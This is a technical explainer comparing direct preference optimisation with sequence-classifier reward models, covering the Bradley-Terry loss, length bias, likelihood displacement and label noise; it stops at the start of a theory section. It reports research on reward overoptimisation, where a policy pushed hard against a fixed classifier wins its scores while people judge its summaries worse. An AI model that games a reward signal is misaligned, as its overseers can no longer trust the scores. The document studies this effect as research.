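# Direct preference optimisation and sequence classifiers as ways to train language models on human preferences

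## Preference pairs, sequence classifiers and DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and sequence classifiers are two ways of using human judgements about text to train a language model. In both, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A sequence classifier is a separate model that learns from many such choices to score any answer, and developers then use the scores to train the language model. DPO adjusts the language model's own probabilities to favour the answers people preferred, without a separate classifier, and the adjusted probabilities also imply a score.

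A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. After training on raw text alone, it can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a large model that correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006, then continues with unrelated facts about the calendar. Developers therefore train the model further, usually on example answers first and then on preferences.

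The older method for the preference stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which is any model that rates the quality of a response to a prompt with a single number. They then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to score well on the reward model while staying near its starting point. OpenAI researchers used this method for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and for the InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their reward models were sequence classifiers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO was cheaper and easier to run, and it spread fast. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 and 3 and Llama 3 Instruct among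 the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

Since the two methods can learn from identical data, one would like to know whether it matters which of them a developer picks.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People can also give feedback by rating single responses or ranking several, but pairwise comparison is among the simplest and most common forms, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). The usual argument for it is that telling a good answer from a bad one takes less skill than writing a good one.

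In the summarisation project, researchers collected several summaries of each Reddit post, some from the current policy, some from its earlier version and some from the people who wrote the posts. Hired labelers then picked the better of two. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking is a fast way to collect pairs, because nine ranked responses contain 36 of them. But those 36 are far from independent, so the number of pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to how much evidence it holds. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

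Labelers often record how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training mostly discards the strength and keeps only which response they preferred, so a slight preference counts the same as an overwhelming one. Lambert also points out that "chosen" is a relative label. It marks the response the labeler preferred, even if both responses are wrong or both are right.

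Many preference pairs today are made without human labelers. In mathematics, a program can mark a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. For open-ended chat, a strong language model can judge the responses. In UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of this kind, such a model rated several responses to each prompt, and users of the dataset commonly pair the top-rated response with a lower-rated one picked at random. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. These pairs are labeled by which model wrote each response, so nobody needs to compare the two. DPO and sequence classifiers can both train on any of these pairs, and both will learn whatever regularities the pairs contain, including accidental ones such as a tendency for chosen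 responses to be longer.

Human labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A choice between two responses is not yet a score for either. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeler preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

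$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95.

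The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. A score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The assumption is strong because it puts all responses to a prompt on a single line, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also requires margins to add up. If A beats B by a margin of 0.8 and B beats C by 0.3, then A must beat C by 1.1, which means A wins 75% of the time. Real preferences need not follow these rules, and Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive. Researchers keep the model because it works well enough in practice and is easy to fit. It remains the common way to describe how labels arise, for example in *Which Pairs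 to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), a study of how to choose the responses that labelers see. Sequence classifiers and DPO both make this assumption in their standard forms, so its failure is not a reason to choose one over the other.

### The sequence classifier

Inside a language model, a large neural network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation. A final layer then converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from these scores come the probabilities for the next token. To build a sequence classifier, developers remove the final layer, or bypass it, and attach a much smaller one that outputs a single number. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the reward is

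$$r(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and response together and $\mathbf{u}$ is a list of weights of the same length. The classifier multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

It takes $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ from the position of the last token, usually a special marker for the end of the text. The underlying network reads from left to right, so only the representation at the last position can reflect the whole response.

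Training goes through the preference pairs as follows. The classifier reads the prompt with the chosen response and outputs one score, then reads the prompt with the rejected response and outputs another. The training program subtracts the second from the first and computes the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the label that the labeler actually chose. A margin of zero costs 0.69. A large positive margin costs almost nothing, and a negative margin costs more the further it falls below zero. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, both in the new output layer and in the network beneath it. Lambert reports that one pass over the data is the most common practice, because more passes invite overfitting.

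The classifier normally starts as a model already trained on example answers, with random values in the new layer. This model can differ, even in size, from the one that will later write the responses. The InstructGPT researchers used classifiers with 6 billion parameters throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, they shifted the finished classifier's output so that answers written by their labelers scored zero on average.

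The name "sequence classifier" comes from software. Transformers, a widely used library of language models, has a ready-made class for "sequence classification" that adds this kind of output layer. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) labels these models "Sequence Classifier" in the results of its benchmark, RewardBench. Some people write "sequential classifier" instead, which is misleading because it suggests several classifiers in a row. A single model reads one sequence of tokens and outputs a number rather than a category. The classification is in the training task, which is to predict which of two responses a person preferred.

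### Direct preference optimisation

DPO keeps the loss and replaces the reward. It works with two copies of one language model. The first is the policy, which changes during training. The second is the reference model, which stays frozen at the point where training began. Each copy assigns a probability to any given response: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, or, as programs do in practice, add up their logarithms. The implicit reward of a response is

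$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ (beta) is a positive constant that the developer sets. The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if training has made it less likely. Putting this reward into the same logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

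$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability due to training, and $\Delta_r$ is the same change for the rejected response. Multiplying either by beta gives that response's implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula for the implicit reward from the RLHF objective, hence their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that DPO does not eliminate reward modelling, since the policy and the reference model together act as a reward model.

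Beta sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference model. The larger beta is, the less the policy's probabilities have to shift to produce a large margin and a low loss. Once the loss is low, further training changes the policy little.

Each training step needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and keep only the policy in memory. The policy doesn't have to generate text during training, because it only assigns probabilities to existing responses, much as a classifier scores them.

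At this stage the two methods are very similar. Razin and colleagues stress that one can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. They then differ only in how they compute the reward. The sequence classifier applies a small extra layer to the hidden representation, while DPO uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

### One pair, scored both ways

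Suppose a sequence classifier gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4, so the reward margin is 0.8. The Bradley-Terry model turns this margin into a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 that a labeler would prefer the chosen response. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 (with natural logarithms, as throughout).

Now take a DPO policy partway through training, with beta at 0.1, and the following log-probabilities for the two responses:

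| | Policy | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected response | −35 | −34 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, the probability is σ(0.3) = 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. Before the first training step, the policy and reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was 0.69. With the same log-probabilities and a beta of 0.5, the margin would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82.

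The DPO policy ranks this pair correctly by implicit reward but not by raw probability. Its log-probability is −35 for the rejected response and −40 for the chosen one, which makes the rejected response about 150 times as likely. Under the reference model it was about 3,000 times as likely, so training has moved the odds well toward the chosen response without reversing them. The implicit reward margin would have to grow from 0.3 to 0.8 for the two responses to be equally likely. Anyone who wants to use a DPO model as a scorer therefore also needs the reference model, because scoring this pair without it reverses the ranking.

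Language models trained on preferences often give the rejected response a higher raw probability than the chosen one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested models on several standard datasets and found that most favoured the chosen response in fewer than 60% of pairs. For one DPO model, Zephyr-7B-DPO, the figure was only 42% on AlpacaFarm's validation data. This is partly because each additional token lowers a response's probability, and chosen responses are often longer. Dividing the log-probability by length raised Zephyr's figure to 54%. But they also found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses. They consider raw probability the more practical measure because a deployed model samples from its own probabilities, not from the ratio to a reference model. Raw probability does show what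 a policy is likely to write, but it is the wrong measure of what DPO has learned about preferences, because the DPO loss contains only the ratio.

The standard measure for a scorer is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so random guessing gives 50%. A DPO policy also gets 50% before its first training step, when all its implicit rewards are zero. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the margin. In the example, the classifier (margin 0.8) and the DPO policy (margin 0.3) each get full credit, and multiplying beta by ten would not change the accuracy. This is convenient because margins from the two methods do not share a natural scale.

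Label noise limits the accuracy a reward model can reach on a preference test set. Lambert and colleagues put the limit for older sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree, so a score of 68% on such a set can be excellent. They built RewardBench largely from pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs, so that a good reward model could in principle get every pair right.

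### A scorer and a writer

DPO training produces a language model that writes responses, while a trained classifier can only score them, because its output layer produces a single number instead of a probability for every token. Using those scores to get better responses takes a second step, which can be done in several ways.

The InstructGPT and summarisation projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the classifier scores it. The training program then subtracts a penalty from the score. The penalty is beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. PPO adjusts the policy to make responses with a high net reward more likely, and the cycle repeats with new responses. This second step needs prompts but no new human labels. It takes a lot of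 computation, about 320 GPU-days for the summarisation model with 6.7 billion parameters.

A simpler option is to have the policy write several responses, score them with the classifier and keep the best. Doing this for each user request is called best-of-N sampling, and it doesn't change the policy's weights. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the best responses. This is called rejection sampling and, according to Lambert, typically uses 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. A sequence classifier can also be combined with DPO. The policy writes new responses, the classifier determines which is chosen and which is rejected, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

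DPO and sequence classifiers can be compared as scorers or as ways to train a policy. To compare them as scorers, researchers train both on the same preference pairs and measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often each gives the higher reward to the response people prefer on unseen pairs. Published benchmarks do not all agree on which is more accurate. To compare them as ways to train a policy, researchers test which final language model writes better responses. They usually measure this by win rate, the share of prompts on which human or machine judges prefer one model's response to the other's.

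A classifier can predict human preferences accurately on a test set and still be a poor guide when a policy is optimised against it. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes a series of policies trained against one fixed classifier, each optimised further than the last. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier optimisation, labellers judged the summaries to be worse, and eventually the classifier's scores ran opposite to human preference. The classifier's accuracy on any given test set stayed the same, but the text it had to score drifted away from the text it had learned from.

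Comparing finished policies also reveals little about the scorers. If a policy trained with a classifier and PPO beats one trained with DPO, the classifier may have scored responses more accurately, but the result could also be due entirely to PPO training the policy on new responses it generates, while ordinary DPO uses only the responses in its dataset.

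## What each method learns from a preference pair

Training a sequence classifier and training a policy with DPO both repeat one small step for every preference pair. The program computes the loss, then moves each weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the negative of the gradient. Because the two methods use the same loss, their gradients have nearly the same formula, and the part that differs explains much of how the methods behave on real data.

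### The two gradients

Let $m$ be the classifier's reward margin on a pair and $\hat m$ the margin in DPO's implicit rewards. The two updates then point in these directions:

$$\text{Classifier:}\quad \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla r(x,y_c) - \nabla r(x,y_r)\big]$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\sigma(-\hat m)\,\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x, y_{c,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t}\mid x, y_{r,<t})\Big]$$

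Here $y_{c,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of the chosen response, $y_{c,<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\nabla$ gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest.

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 3 gets a weight of 0.95, and a pair that it ranks correctly by the same margin gets 0.05. In the worked example above, the classifier's weight would be 0.31 and the DPO policy's 0.43. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO without this factor, the language model could degenerate. The reference model never changes, so it drops out of the bracket and affects the DPO update only through this weight.

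The two methods differ in the bracketed term. The classifier's update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The output layer computes each score from the hidden representation at the last token. The DPO update raises the probability of each token in the chosen response and lowers that of each token in the rejected one.

Razin and colleagues worked out what one such step does to the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the algebra simple, they assumed that training changes only the final layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For the classifier, with step size $\eta$, the change is

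$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y},\; \mathbf{h}_{x,y_c} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y_r}\rangle$$

With a sequence classifier, the other response $\bar y$ gains reward if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its wording affects the reward only through that representation. DPO's formula has a term for each pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in the chosen or rejected response, so three responses of 100 tokens each produce 20,000 terms. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical and can be negative if they differ, so DPO depends more on particular tokens than the classifier does. When training also changes the hidden representations, as it normally does, both formulas gain further terms that depend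 on the network's architecture.

### Response length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training has made every token 1% more likely than it was under the reference model. A 100-token response then has an implicit reward of about 1.0 times beta, and a 300-token response about 3.0 times beta, whatever their quality. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the margin when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when it is shorter. The longer response also contributes more tokens to the gradient. They consider this flaw specific to DPO, because a classifier outputs one number regardless of the response's length. However, a larger margin also lowers the weight on the pair, which their argument leaves out, so the net effect needs to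 be measured.

They measured this by training the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model separately on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. The model trained on longer chosen responses averaged 51.0% over five benchmarks. The one trained on shorter chosen responses averaged 40.6%, well below the 49.7% the model had scored before DPO. Training on shorter chosen responses also lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 37% to 6%.

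Most of the damage came from summing the reward over every token, although the short-chosen pairs do teach the model that shorter is better. A method called SamPO changes only the reward. For each pair, it draws equal numbers of tokens at random from the two responses and sums over those alone. Trained this way on the same short-chosen pairs, the model averaged 49.7%.

DPO models also write longer answers. On the full dataset, ordinary DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 to 372 tokens on average, and SamPO lengthened them to 339. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this increase can be much larger than the length difference between chosen and rejected responses in the training data. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, chosen responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet the DPO policy's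 answers were about twice as long as either. Lower values of beta produced even longer answers.

Park and colleagues then used the DPO model as a scorer. Its implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in reward on the policy's own answers. They interpreted this as a reward model failing on text unlike its training data, a familiar problem in RLHF, but part of the effect follows from how the implicit reward is defined. When a policy samples a token from its own probabilities, the expected logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the reference model's can't be negative. The implicit reward of the policy's own text therefore tends to grow with length, even if the additional words are worthless.

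This is a problem for anyone who wants to label new responses with a DPO model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the winning responses in pairs labeled this way were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter.

Park and colleagues corrected for length during training instead. They added $\alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)$ to the margin inside the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant. A longer chosen response increases the margin, so the policy learns less from that pair. They compared the resulting policies with ordinary DPO policies trained with a higher beta to keep their responses equally short. With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected policies had win rates close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries.

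Classifiers can learn from the data to favour longer responses, even though they have no sum over tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces correlations between reward and length, independent of content quality, from the first uses of RLHF in language models to the present, and notes that preference datasets over-represent long responses among the chosen ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 for two released classifiers, both built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.37 for the classifier from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for the one from Skywork. A correction intended to remove the length signal raised the first figure to 0.44 and did not significantly change the second.

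Some of that correlation may be justified, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two ways of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

DPO does not always lengthen answers, either. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training, averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), DPO shortened the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,729 to 1,502 characters. Training the same model against a classifier lengthened them, to 1,843 characters with PPO and 2,200 with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO has a source of length bias that classifiers lack, but the data and the starting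 model can outweigh it.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response's log-probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. In the worked example, training raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected response's by 1, which gave a margin of 0.3. If training had instead lowered them by 2 and 5, the margin and the loss would have been the same, but the policy would be about one-seventh as likely to write the chosen response as it was before training.

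The average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls along with the loss, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well as training data.

A classifier's score for the chosen response can also fall harmlessly, because only the differences between scores matter. One of Wang and colleagues' classifiers scored the responses in RewardBench from −33.5 to 2.65 and was still among the most accurate of its time. A policy's probabilities, however, must sum to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, some other response must become more likely. The loss does not directly constrain which.

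In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked at where the chosen response's lost probability goes. Their simplest experiment used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token responses. The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Sometimes this was harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes". However, when they trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

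The gradient explains this result. The final layer has a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is high if the hidden representation points in the same direction as its weights. The DPO step pushes the hidden representation toward the weights for "No" and away from those for "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so their weights have much in common, and the common part cancels. The remainder can point toward a token that is unrelated to "No" or even opposite in meaning.

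For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two responses look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k}\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{c,<k}},\; \sum_{k}\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{r,<k}}\Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k}\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{c,<k}}\Big\|^2$$

The first term is the overlap between the two responses' summed hidden representations. The second subtracts the overlap of the chosen response's sum with itself. One experiment sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO on separate groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits between the texts and the overlap of the last hidden representations, didn't predict displacement. The high-scoring pairs often had a rejected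 response that was longer than the chosen one, so displacement and length are not entirely separate problems.

Most worryingly, DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often even when it is trained to prefer refusals. The researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as chosen over compliance, and ran DPO. The model was already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the researchers used a second reward model to break the tie. After training, the model refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. Gemma 2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The updates had made refusals in general less probable, although nothing in the training favoured helpfulness over refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented this. Adding a loss term that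 directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

Displacement damages the policy's outputs, but it does not necessarily make the DPO model a worse scorer. The margin on the training pairs grows as intended in all these experiments. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

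### One-sided and wrong labels

Suppose a dataset contains many labels for one pair of responses, and 80% of them prefer response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Above that value, the labels for B reduce the margin more than the labels for A increase it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same kind of balance for DPO, where a training step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model currently implies.

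If every label favours A, no finite margin minimises the loss. It keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.05 at a margin of 3 to 0.002 at a margin of 6. Most preference datasets contain a single label per pair, so training treats nearly every preference as unanimous, including those that would have split 55 to 45 with more labellers. In practice, the margins stay finite because training stops early and because similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's margins.

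Both methods have this weakness, but in DPO a large margin also means a large change in the policy. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 3 means that training has changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of about ten trillion. As the margin grows without limit, the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's goes to zero at any value of beta, so beta no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) summarises their point as a risk of overfitting when the sampled preferences are deterministic.

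In RLHF, by contrast, the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies only in the later step, when the policy is trained on scores from a fixed classifier. Because those scores are finite, the penalty can limit how far the policy moves even if the classifier is overconfident. The penalty is also computed on responses the policy itself writes, so it accounts for probability that has moved to a response outside the preference pair, which the DPO loss does not measure. However, if developers trained the classifier until its margins were enormous, no ordinary penalty would restrain the policy, so RLHF has this advantage only if classifier training stops well short of fitting the labels perfectly.

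Azar and colleagues' remedy, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which penalises margins above the target as well as below it. This addresses the unlimited margins but not likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token experiments with IPO and found similar drops in likelihood, as expected, because its loss also depends only on the margin between the two responses.

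The weight $\sigma(-m)$ increases the relative influence of wrong labels as training proceeds. The model learns to rank most correctly labeled pairs by a large margin, so their weights shrink toward zero. A mislabeled pair keeps a weight near one because the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label. Later training therefore concentrates on pairs that are either difficult or mislabeled, and the loss does not distinguish between the two. This is another reason for the usual single pass over the data.

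### Ratings, ties and unpaired labels

These losses have no natural target for the margin because a binary label doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. People can supply a target by rating each response separately. A regression reward model has the same architecture as a sequence classifier but is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the rating. Its scores have an absolute meaning, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a prediction of 4 means "perfectly helpful".

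For a long time nobody could tell whether ratings or comparisons made better training data, because no public dataset had both for the same responses. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected both. Annotators first rated two responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared them on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three disagreed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

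The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated closely with the strength of preference (0.90). But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons contain information missing from the ratings.

The reward models trained on the ratings and on the comparisons started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, $s$ is the strength of preference, from 1 to 3, and accuracy on RewardBench is in percent.

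| Training | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | squared error | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r - s)$ | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | $-s\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | $-s\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ | 93.7 |

The margin version requires the scores to differ by more when the preference is stronger. The scaled version has the same effect as repeating a pair two or three times in the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The test has 2,985 pairs, so chance can shift a score by roughly half a point. Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry are therefore indistinguishable, and their advantage over the plain loss is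 modest but probably real.

The same changes helped much less when applied to the DPO loss. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as the judge, the policies scored 52.8 with plain DPO, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with scaling, each with an uncertainty of nearly three points. The paper describes scaled DPO as the best of the three, but its 0.1-point lead over plain DPO is too small to show that DPO benefits from information about the strength of a preference.

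Developers often drop ties, but they don't have to. In either method, they can replace the binary label with a probability $p$ that the first response is better and train on $-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$, where the margin $m$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, which is zero for a tie ($p = 0.5$) and about 2.2 for $p = 0.9$. If the values of $p$ are sensible, this removes the incentive to increase the margin without limit.

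Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry loss, since picking the best of several responses only requires scores in the right order. They propose splitting each pair and training an ordinary binary classifier to predict, for each response alone, whether it won or lost. The classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, is used as the reward. The classifier learns a response's chance of winning against the responses it happened to be paired with, which is not quite the same as its quality.

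The study compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs. To limit the computation, it computed representations of the responses once and trained only small models on top. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with the error rate set at levels from 5% to 38%. Each trained model was judged by the quality of the response it picked from 500 candidates. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, ordinary classification did better, and it was also ahead at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

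Human data is probably noisier than that threshold. If labelers disagreed only because each made independent errors at the same rate, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would imply that about 16% of labels were wrong. But some disagreement may reflect differences of taste rather than errors, and the representations stayed fixed in these experiments, whereas developers normally train the whole network.

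In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts helped, especially when the responses to one prompt were all alike. A classifier can use such comparisons without modification. DPO can make less use of them because the policy's probabilities must sum to one for each prompt, so it cannot raise the implicit reward of every response to a prompt at once.

Some methods related to DPO also learn from unpaired responses. KTO learns from responses that people have individually marked as good or bad, and uses the idea from prospect theory that people value gains and losses differently. BCO trains the policy as a binary classifier. When Lu and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on UltraFeedback with BCO, it scored 52.79% across their five benchmarks, against 52.80% with DPO, and wrote shorter answers, at 316 tokens against 372. Unpaired labels are easier to collect because a user can give a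 thumbs-up without seeing an alternative.

### Responses from other models

The responses in a preference dataset often come from models other than the one being trained. This matters less for a classifier than for direct preference optimisation, because a classifier only has to score the responses. It runs into difficulty later if the policy starts to generate text unlike anything in the training pairs.

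In DPO, the gradient depends on the policy's own probabilities. When training raises a token's probability, the gradient on that token's score in the final layer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the policy already gives it. This factor is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.99 for one at 1%. In text by another model, the tokens to which the policy gives low probability therefore dominate the update, and many of them reflect the other model's habits of phrasing rather than the reason for the preference. Lowering the probability of a rejected response that the policy would almost never have written also does little directly to improve its answers.

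Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs sampled from the reference model. If that model is unavailable, they recommend fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. This makes the chosen responses fairly likely under the policy when DPO begins.

Fresh responses from the policy help in iterative DPO, but pairs of the policy's own responses can be harmful if the two are nearly the same. In the refusal experiments, Llama 3 and Gemma became less cautious after training on pairs of their own responses. When Razin and colleagues instead used responses that a range of other models had written and people had labeled, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not collapse. They attribute this to contrast, because two samples from one cautious model tend to be two similar refusals. The second dataset also had human labels,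 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

For a classifier, the source of the labels can matter more than the source of the text. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter classifier on the harder chat questions in RewardBench. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other where people had decided which response was better, but Skywork's led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided. That classifier's training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged, so it may have learned GPT-4's preferences in particular.

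## Theory: when the two methods should agree

Under ideal conditions, fitting a sequence classifier and then optimising a policy against it leads to the same policy as running DPO. The derivation of DPO proves this and shows what those conditions are.

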